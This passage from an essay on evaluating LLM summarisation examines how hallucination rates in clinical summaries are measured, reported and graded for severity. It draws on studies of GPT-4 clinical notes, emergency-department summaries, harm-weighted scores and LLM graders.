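All of these methods depend on how the evaluator chose the labelled sample. PPI needs a sample that resembles the rest of the output. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula still works if the sample has a different share of hallucinations from the rest of the output, as long as the detector catches the same proportion of hallucinations and raises false alarms at the same rate in both. A collection of hard cases such as FaithBench would fail to meet even that condition.

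Other work tries to reduce human labelling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines several LLM judges with human checks. Its intervals remain valid as labels arrive, so an evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On a collection of news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation with an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and the reduction may be different for an error that occurs in 5% of summaries. A new method should at least beat an estimate from human labels alone, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes among its baselines.

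### One correction for several models

Measuring the detector once and applying the same correction to every model can give badly wrong estimates, although it saves the expense of labelling a separate sample for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this using judges that marked answers to exam questions.

On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. That interval would have made readers wrongly confident that Qwen was more accurate.

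With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, three times the real size. Fiedler concludes that when *J* is that low, evaluators should distrust every estimate. The problem was milder on the mathematics questions, where the judge was fairly good and its *J* did not differ clearly between the models. Even so, the shared correction produced a significant gap of 8.9 points between two models that were almost equal.

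Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with human raters and then run ordinary statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". A judge can agree with people on nearly every summary and still score one system slightly lower than they would, and with enough summaries this bias produces a statistically significant difference.

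### Why clinical rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation. They attribute the variation to differences in task difficulty and evaluation method.

The unit alone could explain much of the gap. The lower figure is a share of sentences, from a study that the next section describes. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, independently of each other, the share of documents with at least one depends on their length:

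| Sentences in the document | Documents with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 36% |
| 65 | 62% |

So the two ends of the range could in principle come from the same model writing long documents. This is unlikely, since few summaries have 65 sentences and errors cluster. But nobody can rule it out from the figures alone, because Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not name the study behind 61.6% or state what it counted. They also quote a rate of 42% for GPT-4, which is a share of summaries.

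The range is also hard to trace. Khoruzhaya and colleagues credit it to a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, but the text of the review does not contain it. Bednarczyk and colleagues chose not to compare the models' performance in detail because the studies' limitations would have made the comparison meaningless.

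Ten of the 30 studies used only automatic scores, mostly ROUGE, which does not measure how often summaries hallucinate. The other 20 had people assess the summaries, but ten of those used between 2 and 50 documents. If a study finds hallucinations in 4 of 50 summaries, its rate is 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 19%. Two studies this small could therefore publish quite different rates by chance, even with the same model, documents and definition. Only four of the 20 reported how well their assessors agreed.

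Bednarczyk and colleagues cite a suggestion that tests of clinical decision support should use at least 130 documents. A sample of that size would help, but if 10 of the 130 summaries contained hallucinations, the interval for the hallucination rate would still be 4% to 14%.

The rate also depends on how hallucination is defined. As the doctor's note showed, three reasonable labelling rules can give rates of 25%, 50% and 62.5% for one summary. Outside medicine, the term can cover other kinds of failure. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, defines the hallucination rate as 100 minus the model's score. For open-ended tasks, a judge marks each answer out of five, so an answer that gets four marks counts as a 20% hallucination rate in the average, whether or not it contains an invented fact. Some tasks ask for a particular length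 or format, and missing the required length also raises a model's hallucination rate.

### What a published frequency must state

Khoruzhaya and colleagues' checklist has 24 items, including 95% confidence intervals where they apply, a justification for the sample size, the full prompts, and evidence of how well any LLM judge agrees with people. Eleven experts from one country drew it up, and nobody had formally tried it on real papers before publication. Fiedler gives a shorter list for results that rely on LLM judges. Together with the calculations above, they suggest a minimum for any published hallucination rate:

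- **The counts and the unit.** "8 of 100 summaries" is clear, while "8%" could refer to summaries, sentences or claims.
- **The labelling rule.** The report should state what happened to true additions and doubtful cases.
- **The test.** Readers need to know how the evaluator chose the documents, what the instruction was, and which version of the model wrote the summaries.
- **The length of the summaries.** The average number of claims or words lets readers judge whether two rates per summary are comparable.
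- **The answer rate.** The report should give the number of documents that the model declined.
- **The labeller.** For people, this means their number and their agreement. For a detector, it means the version, the cut-off, and the sensitivity and specificity on this output, with the number of human labels behind them.
- **Any correction.** The report should give the raw rate as well as the corrected one, name the method, and state whether each model had its own labelled sample.
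- **The interval.** It should come with an explanation of which uncertainty it includes and whether the calculation kept related summaries together.

A claim that one system beats another also needs the difference between them, with its own interval, from documents that both summarised.

Most of this fits in a short paragraph. For system B, it could read:

> System B (version 2.1, March 2026) was asked to summarise 100 clinic letters, drawn at random from one hospital's records for 2025, and it declined none. The instruction it was given is in the appendix. The summaries averaged 10 claims and 200 words. Two clinicians labelled every claim, counting it as supported only if a reader could conclude it from the letter (κ = 0.71), and a third settled their disagreements. Eight summaries contained at least one unsupported claim (8%, 95% Wilson interval 4% to 15%). Of the 1,000 claims, 30 were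 unsupported (3%, interval roughly 1% to 5%, from resampling whole letters).

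## Grading severity

The 30 unsupported claims in system B's summaries could all be harmless background facts, or one of them could be a wrong dose. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to decide what the grade measures and then grade each claim.

### Three meanings of severity

Researchers use "severity" for at least three properties of a hallucination:

- **Distance:** how far the summary departs from the source.
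- **Obviousness:** how easily a reader would notice the error.
- **Harm:** what could happen if a reader relied on it.

An example in *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) shows how these can differ. A hospital note describes a patient who was well until headaches began 10 days earlier. Scans found a mass in the head and a probable enlarged lymph node. They suggested a possible benign tumour, and the laboratory result was pending. A model's summary describes a 10-year-old boy whose cancer has spread to a lymph node, and also calls the tumour benign. The ratings in this table are illustrative.

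| Error | Distance | Obviousness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is 10 years old. | Large: the note gives no age | High for anyone who has met the patient | Low if the reader notices |
| The cancer has spread. | Large: the note does not mention spread | Low | High: it could change the treatment |
| The tumour is benign. | Small: the note gives this as a possibility | Low | High: nobody may look for the pending result |

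Published scales cover different columns of this table. RAGTruth, the collection of labelled outputs that Vectara used in training its detector, separates evident hallucinations from subtle ones, so it measures how obvious they are. An evident hallucination may do less harm than a subtle one, because the reader is more likely to catch it.

The five-point scale in *AgenticSum* mainly measures how far a whole summary departs from its source. A rating of 1 means the source note supports all the content, and 5 means extensive fabricated or contradictory information. A summary with one wrong dose and 20 correct statements would get a low rating, however dangerous the dose. Piya and Beheshti call this rating "severity" when people assign it, but call a similar five-point rating by a language model "hallucination frequency".

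They used the scale to test a system that finds and rewrites unsupported passages. The first drafts had average ratings between 3.7 and 4.1, and the revised summaries averaged about 2. All 23 raters saw the same three pairs of summaries, so the result is good evidence about those pairs but weak evidence about other notes.

### Fix the reader and the use first

For someone choosing a system, the most important sense of severity is the harm an error could cause. Reiter gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably not change the patient's care. He cites earlier work that calls the first kind of error critical and the second non-critical.

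Even this judgement depends on the situation. If the doctor suspects food poisoning, a summary that invents the same symptoms in the patient's wife could mislead the diagnosis, because her illness would be evidence about what the couple ate. One could therefore object that severity is not a property of the error, and that no grade can be right for every reader.

An evaluator still doesn't need a grade for every reader. The grading guide can specify who reads the summary, what they decide from it, and whether they also see the source. For the hospital in the earlier examples, it might specify a family doctor who reads the summary in place of the letter and uses it to decide on treatment and follow-up. If the hospital later sends the same summaries to patients, someone has to grade the errors again, because a doctor can easily cancel an unnecessary review, while a patient who has recovered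 may take a morning off work to attend it.

With the family doctor as the reader, the four unsupported claims in the summary of the doctor's note could be graded as follows:

| Unsupported claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is an antibiotic. | Minor | It is true, and the doctor knows it. |
| Review is due in ten days. | Minor | The patient may attend an unnecessary appointment. |
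| The patient has been vomiting. | Major | The doctor may order tests or change the drug. |
| A chest infection caused the cough. | Major | The doctor may treat a guess as a diagnosis. |

The guide should also tell graders to assume that nobody corrects the error. Otherwise some graders will rate an error as less severe because a careful doctor would spot it, and others won't.

Outside medicine, the harm may be financial or reputational. Reiter mentions a study of tourism texts that grades errors by low, medium or high business impact, and a translation evaluation method that grades them as neutral, minor or major. Inventing a swimming pool in a hotel description could be a high-impact error for a travel company.

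### Major and minor errors in 450 clinical notes

The 1.47% rate in the previous section comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, which gave 450 notes. Most experiments tried a different prompt or workflow.

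Fifty doctors were paid £5 a note to label the notes. Two doctors checked each note, comparing every sentence with the transcript to find hallucinations and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
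|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows divide the counts by 450. A single hallucination is more likely to cause harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that graded only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

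The 191 hallucinations fell into four types:

- 82 fabrications, with no basis in the transcript
- 56 negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact
- 33 contextual errors, which mixed unrelated topics
- 20 errors of causality, in which the model guessed at the cause of a condition

Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most worrying because they contradicted what someone had said in the consultation, and a later reader could not tell which version was right. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, which often contains instructions for colleagues or patients.

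The overall rate of 1.47% combines 18 experiments, so it does not describe any one system. One experiment used notes written by clinicians, and another tested whether the model could repair a faulty note. A single unsuccessful workflow produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. If its notes were about as long as the others, the rate without it would be roughly 1.1%.

### Combining consequence with likelihood

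Asgari and colleagues also assessed the risk from major errors, using a method adapted from safety rules for medical devices. It combines the worst consequence of an error with its likelihood. The consequence depends on both the injury and the number of people affected:

| Consequence | If it affects one patient | If it affects several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Not used | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
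| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience |
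| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience | Not used |

"Major" means something different here than in the two-grade scale. A hallucination that sends a patient to an unnecessary appointment changes the patient's management, so it could count as a major error with a minor consequence.

Likelihood has five levels, from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, to "very high", for errors in more than 90%. "Medium" covers 10% to 60%. Consequence and likelihood together give a risk score, so a rare error that could kill and a common one that causes inconvenience can both need attention.

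The likelihood scale has two problems. In a set of 25 notes, one faulty note is already 4%, so an error can fall in the lowest group only if it never occurs. The scale also measures how often an error appears in notes, but the chance of injury depends on further events, such as whether the doctor relies on the faulty sentence and whether the patient or a pharmacist notices.

### What changed between prompts

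The grades were useful for comparing prompts, because some changes affected major and minor errors differently. Each row below covers 25 notes.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
| 5: extract facts first, then write the note | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |
| 8: structured prompt with new template and style rules | 1 | Not stated | 10 | 74 |
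| 6: output in fixed data fields | 4 of both grades | | 61 | 130 |
| 11: fixed data fields with style rules and set headings | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54 |

Extracting facts before writing made every result worse. The other changes mainly reduced omissions. Between experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

Major hallucinations fell by 75%, from four in experiment 3 to one in experiment 8, but there were only five in total. If both prompts were equally likely to produce a major hallucination, a split at least that uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. The drop in major omissions from 24 to 10 is harder to attribute to chance. A split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time if omissions were independent, and somewhat more often if they cluster in particular notes.

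It is also unclear which change helped. The prompt in experiment 8 had a new template, an instruction to record important negative findings, and an option to enter "unknown" where the transcript gave no information. It also no longer included a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death. Because the prompts were developed and compared on the same transcripts, the best one may do worse on new consultations.

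Asgari and colleagues write that their best prompts brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-taking. Those rates come from an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and they are not limited to major errors. Experiment 8 had 84 omissions of both grades combined, or 3.4 per note, only slightly below the human average of four. In Asgari and colleagues' own experiment with clinician-written notes, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but left out less.

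All the authors worked for Tortus AI when they wrote the paper, and one was its chief executive. The company's product had used the baseline prompts. Two of the authors reviewed all the labels and scored the clinical impact of the errors. The paper declares no competing interests, but the people who assigned the final grades had a stake in the result. This doesn't show that the grades are wrong, but independent graders would make the findings more convincing.

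### Emergency-department summaries

The 42% rate for GPT-4 that Khoruzhaya and colleagues quote matches the rate in a study with a finer scale of harm. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 randomly chosen visits to a hospital in San Francisco. Two junior doctors checked each summary and found hallucinations in 42%, omissions in 47% and "inaccuracies" in 10%. Inaccuracies were errors whose correct version appeared in the note. Many contradictions therefore counted as inaccuracies, so the share of summaries with a hallucination in the sense used here lies between 42% and 52%.

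An experienced emergency physician then scored every error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death).

| Type of error | Errors | Average harm score | Errors scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 2 |

The average across all errors was 0.57, and Williams and colleagues describe the potential for harm as low. Most of the hallucinations do look harmless. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy. In many others it added standard advice, such as when to return to the emergency department, which was often appropriate for the patient.

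One hallucination, which attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, scored 6. It contributed about 30% of the total harm score for all 48 hallucinations, but the average of 0.42 does not reveal it. Averaging also gives each step on the scale equal weight, so seven errors that each cause mild inconvenience count as much as one that could kill.

The stroke error came from GPT-4's attempt to fill in a blacked-out passage. GPT-4 might not have made it with the complete note, so the worst hallucination in the study may be a product of the test. Notes in normal use would not have these gaps, and evaluators can avoid them by replacing names and dates with realistic invented ones.

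One physician assigned the harm scores, which Williams and colleagues added after the main study. The doctors' initial agreement of over 90% was on whether errors were present, so it does not support the scores.

### Rehabilitation summaries in Kyoto

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026), a small study at a 290-bed hospital, reused the major and minor grades. A commercial AI service drafted discharge summaries from patients' records. Nakano and Imura, both physical therapists, checked 11 drafts against the records and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of which they graded as major.

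Five of the six fabrications were major, including conditions that the patient did not have. Contextual errors were the most common type, with 12 cases, five of them major. Typically, the draft presented an old measurement of the patient's abilities as the current one. Because the old value is in the record, a checker who looks only for the number will find it and may accept the claim.

Nakano and Imura changed the rule for "major" to suit their documents. They counted an error as major if it could cause problems in managing the patient, including rehabilitation planning and handover between staff. This is arguably broader than the original rule. They also left out the five levels of consequence because they thought a rehabilitation summary was unlikely to lead to death or permanent disability.

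In Kyoto, 53% of hallucinations were graded major, compared with 44% in the study by Asgari and colleagues. The Kyoto figure is based on 19 hallucinations and has a 95% Wilson interval of 32% to 73%, so the shares may not differ. But the Kyoto drafts contained an average of 0.91 major hallucinations each, compared with 0.19 for the notes written from consultations in the Asgari study. The number of major errors per document is more useful for judging safety than the share graded major, because a system can have a low share simply by making many trivial errors.

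These summaries were drafts, and a therapist corrected each one before it became final. The grades therefore describe how serious an error would be if nobody checked the draft. They can also guide the checking, since diagnoses and measurements deserve more attention than the rest of the summary.

### Weighting the grades

An evaluator who wants one number can give each grade a weight:

weighted score = sum of (weight × number of errors) ÷ number of summaries.

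Suppose clinicians grade the unsupported claims of systems A and B from the previous section. They find 16 minor errors and 4 major ones in A's 100 summaries, and 29 minor errors and 1 major one in B's 100. If a minor error has a weight of 1 and a major error a weight of *w*, A scores (16 + 4*w*) ÷ 100 and B scores (29 + *w*) ÷ 100.

| Weight of a major error | System A | System B | Worse score |
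|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.32 | B |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | A |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.37 | A |
| 24 | 1.12 | 0.53 | A |

System A scores worse when 16 + 4*w* is greater than 29 + *w*, or when *w* is greater than 13 ÷ 3 (about 4.3). The choice between the systems therefore depends on whether a major error is worse than about 4.3 minor ones, which is easier to judge than how bad a major error is on an absolute scale. If a typical minor error leads to a needless appointment and a typical major error to a wrong dose, most doctors would probably say it is.

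Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, use weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. Their benchmark tests the advice models give about patients, not summarisation, and is based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They tried many combinations of weights and looked for a region where small changes barely altered the ranking of the models. Then they chose the lowest weights at which the rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

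Stability is useful in a leaderboard, but it is not evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. If severe errors are weighted heavily enough, they alone determine the ranking, and changing the other weights has little effect.

Using the weights for another test is also risky, because the result depends on how the two sets of grades correspond. If "minor" means mild and "major" means severe, a major error counts 24 times as much as a minor one, and A does worse. But if the minor errors could cause moderate harm, a major error counts only three times as much (24 to 8), and B does worse.

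The evaluator should therefore publish the number of errors in each grade beside any weighted score, so that readers can apply their own weights. For A and B, the report could give the counts, the scores at a weight of 8, and the weight at which their order changes.

The evidence is also limited, because A and B made only five major errors between them. Chance could easily produce the four-to-one split. A's four errors are in different summaries, so 4% of its summaries contain a major error (95% Wilson interval 1.6% to 9.8%). For B the rate is 1% (0.2% to 5.4%). A high weight on major errors magnifies this uncertainty. At a weight of 24, one more major error would raise B's score from 0.53 to 0.77.

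### Severe errors that a test never finds

Suppose an evaluator checks 300 summaries and finds no severe error. If the true rate of severe errors is *p* and the summaries are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a system that makes a severe error in nearly 1 summary in 100 could still pass. A hospital that uses it to summarise 50,000 letters a year could have up to 500 summaries with a severe error.

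| Summaries checked without finding a severe error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of summaries gives nearly the same answer. (The Wilson interval for 0 out of 300 ends slightly higher, at 1.3%, because it leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side instead of 5% on one.) The first row applies to experiment 11 in Asgari and colleagues' study. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes was encouraging, but up to about 11% of such notes could still contain one.

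Checking 3,000 summaries by hand is expensive, so an evaluator can screen them with a detector and have people grade only the ones it flags. If the detector catches 80% of severe errors and people find none in the flagged summaries, the highest plausible rate of severe errors is 0.1% ÷ 0.8, or about 0.13%. This calculation requires the detector's sensitivity to severe errors specifically. A detector that catches 80% of all hallucinations may catch a smaller share of severe ones, since a sentence with a swapped name or an outdated value shares most of its wording with the source.

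Another approach is to collect documents in which a mistake would be dangerous, such as letters that change a dose, list an allergy, rule out an earlier diagnosis or describe a relative's illness. A set of 100 such letters may reveal failures that 1,000 ordinary ones would not. The results belong in a separate row, as with other hand-picked documents.

### Who should assign the grades

Graders need to know how readers use the summaries. A family doctor can judge whether an invented symptom would change a prescription, and a person without medical training usually can't. Fifteen of the 23 raters in the *AgenticSum* study had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification. That may be enough for judging how much of a summary the source note supports, but not for judging harm.

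Graders should see the claim, the relevant part of the source and the description of the reader. As with labelling, at least two people should grade blind and separately. Experts can disagree about harm even when they agree that something is wrong.

Published agreement figures can hide disagreement about severity. For NOHARM, three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 meant that the action was appropriate and that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. Wu and colleagues report that the ratings were "concordant", meaning within two points of each other, for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Under that definition, three physicians who answered 7, 8 and 9 were concordant, although each had chosen a different level of harm.

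Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy, and they counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did. If one disagreed, the error moved down a level and its weight fell from 24 to 8. This protects the score from one unusually strict physician, but it can also discard a warning from the physician who knows the condition best. FaithBench instead keeps the worst label that any annotator gives. An evaluator can report both counts, for example 5 errors that all three graders called severe and 12 that at least one did.

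### Grading with a language model

Using a language model to assign the grades is inexpensive, but the results can look reliable even if nobody has compared them with human judgements. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations in speech transcription software, using recordings of company earnings calls as the source. They defined a hallucination as a word or phrase with no counterpart in the audio. GPT-4o mini graded each one as minor, moderate or severe, where "severe" meant that it contradicted or altered the meaning.

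The model graded every case five times, and the most common answer became the label. Agreement was above 0.79 on Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works with more than two sets of labels. However, all five sets came from the same model, so high agreement could also mean that it repeated the same mistakes. People also labelled this collection, with a kappa of 0.87, but they marked where the hallucinations were, not how severe they were.

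This grader may also be unreliable. In a separate test, Barański and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to detect hallucinations by comparing one system's transcripts with the correct text. Only 30% of its flags were right, and it missed 37% of the hallucinations. Detecting an error and grading it are different tasks, but both require the model to recognise how the meaning has changed.

More than a quarter of each transcription system's hallucinations were graded severe, and for three of the seven systems the share was above 38%. Moderate errors were the least common. The most common hallucinations were short phrases such as "thank you", "okay" and "yes". A grader needs the surrounding conversation to judge how much these matter, because an extra "yes" is harmless between two sentences but is a false answer after an investor asks whether the company expects a loss.

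To test a model as a grader, the evaluator should compare its grades with those of experts and look separately at the major errors. In this invented example, both graded the same 100 hallucinations:

| | Model: major | Model: minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: major** | 12 | 8 |
| **Experts: minor** | 4 | 76 |

The model's grades match the experts' 88% of the time, but it misses 8 of the 20 major errors. A hospital that acted only on the errors the model graded as major would overlook those 8.

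In NOHARM, physicians graded the harm of 4,249 possible actions in advance. A language model then only matched each piece of advice to the list, so its judgement did not affect the harm grades. On 1,410 labels of whether the advice included an action, the model's agreement with three physicians averaged 0.80 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The physicians' agreement with each other was 0.78.

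The same approach would work well for omissions from summaries, because experts can grade the key facts in each document before the test. It is harder to apply to hallucinations, since nobody can list everything a model might invent. The evaluator could have several models summarise each document, ask experts to find and grade the unsupported claims, and use software to recognise the same claims in later summaries. A person would still need to grade any new unsupported claims.

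### Measuring harm in readers

All these grades are predictions about what a reader would do, and an experiment can test them. Researchers would prepare two summaries of each patient record in a set, identical except that one contains a hallucination. They would randomly assign each doctor to read one version and ask what treatment the doctor would choose. If 10% choose the wrong treatment after reading the faithful version and 30% after reading the faulty one, the hallucination causes 20 extra wrong decisions per 100 readers. An error that experts graded as major but that changes no decisions may deserve a lower grade for that use.

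The study of product reviews described earlier measured something similar, namely whether readers of the original reviews and readers of the summaries said they would buy the product. But it compared whole summaries with whole reviews, so it can't show the effect of any single error.

Readers' decisions can differ from what the text would suggest. In a trial in the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write plans for six patients each, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors often left out the model's good recommendations. Readers may ignore bad information in the same way, and expert grades would then overestimate the harm. But if readers trust a fluent summary and stop checking, as they also may, a hallucination would do more harm than a grader would expect when assuming a careful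 reader.

Such experiments are too slow to run for every error, so they are most useful for checking the grading guide. Researchers could test, say, ten errors from each grade and see whether the major ones change more decisions than the minor ones. The participants should be the readers the guide was written for, with the same time pressure and access to the source as they have at work. A doctor with ten minutes and the original letter will catch errors that they would miss with one minute and only the summary.
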